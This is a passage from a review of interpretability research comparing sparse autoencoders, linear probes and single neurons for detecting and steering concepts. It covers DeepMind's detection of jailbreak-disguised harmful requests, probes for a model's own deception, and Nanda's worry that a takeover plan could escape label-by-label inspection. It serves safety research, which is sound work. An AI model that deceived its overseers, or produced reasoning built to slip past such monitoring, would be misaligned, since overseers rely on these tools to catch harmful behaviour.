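Some of the 113 tasks are fairly abstract, including several on justice, virtue and logical entailment. Others concern US states or programming languages. Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that SAE latents fail to represent complex concepts, but they don't rate the tasks for abstractness or report separate averages. For a few tasks, one can compare the best single latent with a logistic regression on the whole activation:

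| Task | AUC of best latent | The latent's automatic label mentions | AUC of probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences containing "living room" | 0.999 | Living rooms and parlours | 1.000 |
| Names of basketball players | 0.943 | Basketball teams and players | 0.995 |
| Questions about causes | 0.947 | Questions beginning with "Why?" | 0.984 |
| Questions about beliefs | 0.638 | Status or condition in technical or medical text | 0.985 |

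The results for questions about someone's beliefs fit the idea that abstract concepts are harder for a single latent to detect. The probe detected these questions almost perfectly, while the best single latent did little better than guessing, even though the researchers tried each of the 128 latents that differed most between the two classes. But the gap between the probe and the best latent is smaller for questions about causes than for basketball players. This is probably because the word "why" is such a good cue, and the researchers list the latent for causes as potentially spurious. The comparison can't settle whether abstract concepts are harder, because it covers only four tasks, which the researchers picked out as interesting.

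Many concepts don't seem to have a latent of their own. As the researchers increased the number of latents from 1 to 512, the probe's accuracy on most tasks rose smoothly. If one latent had captured each concept, accuracy would have been high with one latent and stayed level as more were added. The SAE may have split each concept among many latents, although the probe could also have been combining latents only loosely related to the concept.

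None of the comparisons in this literature isolates the effect of abstractness. Doing so would require concrete and abstract concepts that are equally common in the SAE's training text and equally easy for a probe to detect. Otherwise, a larger gap between SAEs and probes on abstract concepts might only reflect the concepts' rarity or unclear labels.

### Detecting harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect a more clearly abstract concept, the harmfulness of a user's request, regardless of its wording or whether the model refused it. They reasoned that if each latent stood for something the model really uses, a classifier based on a few latents should be less likely than an ordinary probe to rely on accidental patterns, and should work better on unfamiliar prompts.

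They took harmful requests from HarmBench, a collection for testing safety training, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. To make the task harder, they put some harmful requests inside jailbreaks to make them look less harmful. They also turned some harmful-looking text into harmless requests, for example by asking how many words it contained. A latent for alarming vocabulary should fire both on a request for bomb-making instructions and on a request to count the words in that request, though only the first is harmful.

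The researchers trained their classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other collections, with different jailbreaks and harmless disguises. One of the new disguises asked the model to repeat the text in capital letters. A linear probe on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B had an AUC of 1.0 on the training data and above 0.999 on the test prompts.

The best single latent from the public SAE didn't fit even the training data well. Groups of roughly 5 to 20 latents did nearly as well as the probe on familiar kinds of prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, though the researchers had predicted the opposite. Training the SAE further on conversations closed about half the gap. In some cases, the best single latent from the SAEs trained this way did nearly as well as the probe.

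Part of the problem was that the SAE's reconstructions lost information. The researchers trained a linear probe on the reconstructions and compared it with the original probe by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The new probe's AUC was less than 0.001 lower on the training data but 0.048 lower on the unfamiliar prompts. A poor choice of latents can't explain this loss, because a probe on the reconstructions can draw on every latent.

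#### Does the model have a concept of harmful intent?

The DeepMind team are unsure why the latents did worse. The model might have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the SAE could be working correctly while the probe combines many smaller concepts. The SAE might instead have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them. Or it might have latents for accidental patterns that are as useful to a classifier as its latents for the real concepts, so that training the classifier doesn't favor the real ones. The researchers guess that several of these are true.

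The probe worked on new jailbreaks, so it probably doesn't rely on a simple surface cue. But the researchers describe holding out jailbreaks, disguises and collections of prompts, not kinds of harm. A probe that combined separate directions for weapons, fraud and malware might have passed the same test. The results show that the activations contain enough information to detect these harmful requests, but are weaker evidence that the model has one general concept of harm.

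The SAE also helped improve the probe. In an early version of the data, one of the best latents for telling the two classes apart seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers then found that only the harmless collection contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before training the final probes. They doubt they would have noticed the question marks with linear probes alone. Without this cleaning, the linear probe would probably have relied on the same cues and done worse on the unfamiliar prompts.

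In this experiment, the user has the harmful intent and the model only has to recognise it. The DeepMind team also cite a comparison by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that is closer to enacted deception because it concerns deceptive behaviour by the model itself. Linear probes again did better than SAE probes in that comparison.

After these results and similar ones from other groups, the DeepMind team made basic research on SAEs a lower priority, though they did not conclude that SAEs are useless. They argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find realistic tasks where SAEs beat simpler methods. They also noted that the few successes tend to involve simple concepts, such as whether a piece of code is a regular expression (a search pattern).

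### Dictionaries built from labels

A probe gives a direction for one concept. Researchers with labels for every property that matters in a task can build a dictionary of such directions and compare it with an SAE's. Makelov and colleagues did this for a small task in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The relevant properties are the two names and their order, so the researchers could label them all exactly.

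The SAEs learned interpretable features for this task, but editing them gave less control over the model's answer than editing the supervised directions. The SAE features could also miss a property that the model relied on when another property was slightly stronger. That could be a serious problem for abstract concepts with a faint signal, but this result comes from names and word order, which are among the most concrete properties of text. Nobody could build a complete dictionary of supervised directions for deception, because nobody knows all the properties that a deceiving model uses.

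### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

Wu, Arora and colleagues compared SAEs with other methods on a larger scale in *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of 500 concepts. They had a language model write texts with and without each concept, then tested which methods could tell the two kinds of text apart using Gemma-2-2B. According to Peng and colleagues' summary in *Position*, four baselines did better than the SAE, including logistic regression and asking a language model whether the concept was present.

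For steering, the methods had to make the model answer a question such as "where should I visit today?" while bringing in a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model judged whether the answer was fluent, relevant to the question and related to the concept. The SAE method increased the value of the latent that best predicted the concept. Fine-tuning the model on suitable examples and prompting it to include the concept both worked better.

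*AxBench* tests whether a text mentions a concept more than whether the text enacts it. Its instructions for writing the texts ask for a response that "incorporates elements related to" the concept, if possible without copying words from its definition. Avoiding those words makes the texts harder to recognise by vocabulary alone, but if the concept were deception, an answer about con artists would still follow the instructions. A high score would therefore not show that a method can detect or cause deception by the model.

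#### Replies to the steering results

A latent that predicts a concept in the input may have little effect on the output. Arad and colleagues (2025) propose scoring a latent's effect on the output separately from its response to the input, and report that latents rarely score highly on both. When they discarded latents with a weak effect on the output, steering with SAEs became two to three times as effective and roughly competitive with supervised methods. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found a consistent difference between input-based and output-based labels. An analyst might therefore need one latent to detect a concept and another to steer the model with it.

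Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) call *Steering LLMs?* a partial rebuttal of *AxBench*. They report that SAEs come close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, on the same benchmark if a supervised procedure selects and labels the latents. They also found evidence that this kind of steering may not require very sparse SAEs. Both replies suggest that the original comparison underestimated SAEs by using the wrong latents. However, using labelled examples to choose latents gives up one of the main advantages of SAEs, which is that they learn without labels.

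SAEs can also fall far behind simpler methods on concrete concepts. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a test of making Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer in a chosen language. A direction computed from the difference between average activations scored 84.5 on a measure of whether the answer was relevant and in the right language. The same method applied to SAE latents scored 42.3. The two used different layers, which may account for part of the gap.

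### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues accept the negative results but think the tests used SAEs for the wrong task. In the probing and steering tests, researchers choose a concept in advance and then try to detect or produce it, and many good methods exist for that. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are more useful for finding unknown concepts, such as what makes readers click on a headline or what a model represents while adding two numbers. A familiar concept still counts as unknown if the researcher couldn't have said beforehand that it was the relevant one. For example, a researcher may not know that surprise predicts clicks.

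Some concepts that SAEs have suggested in this way are fairly abstract. One latent, from an SAE applied to speeches to the US Congress, has the label "Criticizes inaction or lack of progress by Congress". It activates on examples including a complaint that a bill contains no action and the old saying that evil triumphs when good men do nothing. However, nearly all the published examples contain some form of "do" or the word "action", so the latent may respond to a small set of words rather than to the abstract concept.

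This matters less when the SAE is only used to generate hypotheses. A political scientist who wants to know whether one party complains more about inaction can ask people to label a sample of speeches, so the answer doesn't depend on what the latent detects. If the SAE misses a concept, though, the results won't show that it is missing.

Whether a safety question involves an unknown concept depends on how it is phrased. The answer to "What changed in this model when it began giving malicious answers?" is a concept not known in advance, and OpenAI's persona latents helped answer that question. "Is this model lying to me?" already specifies the concept, so a probe seems the better tool, but training one requires examples of the model lying, which are scarce and hard to label. An SAE probably wouldn't make up for the shortage, since Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes did no better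 on average than other probes when training data was scarce.

Even for discovery, the advantage of SAEs may partly be convenience. Kantamneni and colleagues found the punctuation problem in the ChatGPT data by looking at latents, then showed that they could have found it by looking at the text that an ordinary probe scored highest. However, a probe produces only one direction, which may mix several cues. A ranked list of latents can show punctuation, length and topic as separate candidates, and public catalogues often already label the latents.

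### Reading neurons directly

Another response to the shortcomings of SAEs is to go back to the model's own neurons. Researchers turned to SAEs largely because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that the neurons in a language model's feed-forward layers are as sparse a set of features as SAE latents. They use these neurons to trace what contributes to a model's output, without training a dictionary first. But sparsity alone doesn't make a neuron interpretable.

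In an October 2026 essay called *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues more broadly that most neurons have one main meaning and that researchers, himself included, gave up looking for it too early. A well-known neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and Cammarata now believes that it detects a V shape. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, it also responds to foxes' faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes lower its activation.

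In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counts the two ends of a neuron's range, which he calls poles, separately. He reports that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. For GPT-2 XL, an older model, Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in 2023, but now thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning.

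Comparing 1.7% with 90% overstates the improvement because the two figures come from different models, and the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz warns against comparing them directly. The 1.7% and 70% figures refer to the same model, and with 500 neurons the sampling error is only about four percentage points. But Cammarata had better tools the second time, and he may have been more generous about what counts as one meaning.

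That standard is the main point of disagreement. Cammarata allows a neuron's meaning to extend to related text. One neuron responds to the letters "iy", then to "diy" and also to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and that several of its examples still look like mixtures to him. He called the work interesting but not a significant update to the overall picture.

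Cammarata says in the essay that neurons for feelings and social cues are among the most common he has found, and describes one that tracks a sense of righteousness when a bargain turns out better than the expensive alternative. If that description is accurate, the neuron responds to something much more specific and less tied to vocabulary than most of the SAE features with labels about deception. But a description this elaborate needs testing on hard cases, such as a smug remark about an expensive purchase or a bargain that the buyer regrets. The 90% figure counts neurons for which someone found a main function, but doesn't measure how reliably those neurons fire on paraphrases or stay inactive on similar text that lacks the concept. The technical paper that might supply such tests had not appeared when the essay came out.

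Cammarata calls deception a useful starting point, but he thinks a model's deceptive behaviour probably has smaller parts that nobody will recognise without looking, so he doesn't expect to find a single neuron for it. He therefore recommends working out as much of the network as possible before trying to measure any one fuzzy concept. A probe starts with the concept and doesn't identify its parts.

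Nanda doubts that a list of a model's parts would be complete enough. According to Hindustan Times, he worries that a neuron for pointed objects could contribute to a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Even if both neurons were labeled accurately, an analyst who read the labels one at a time would see nothing alarming.
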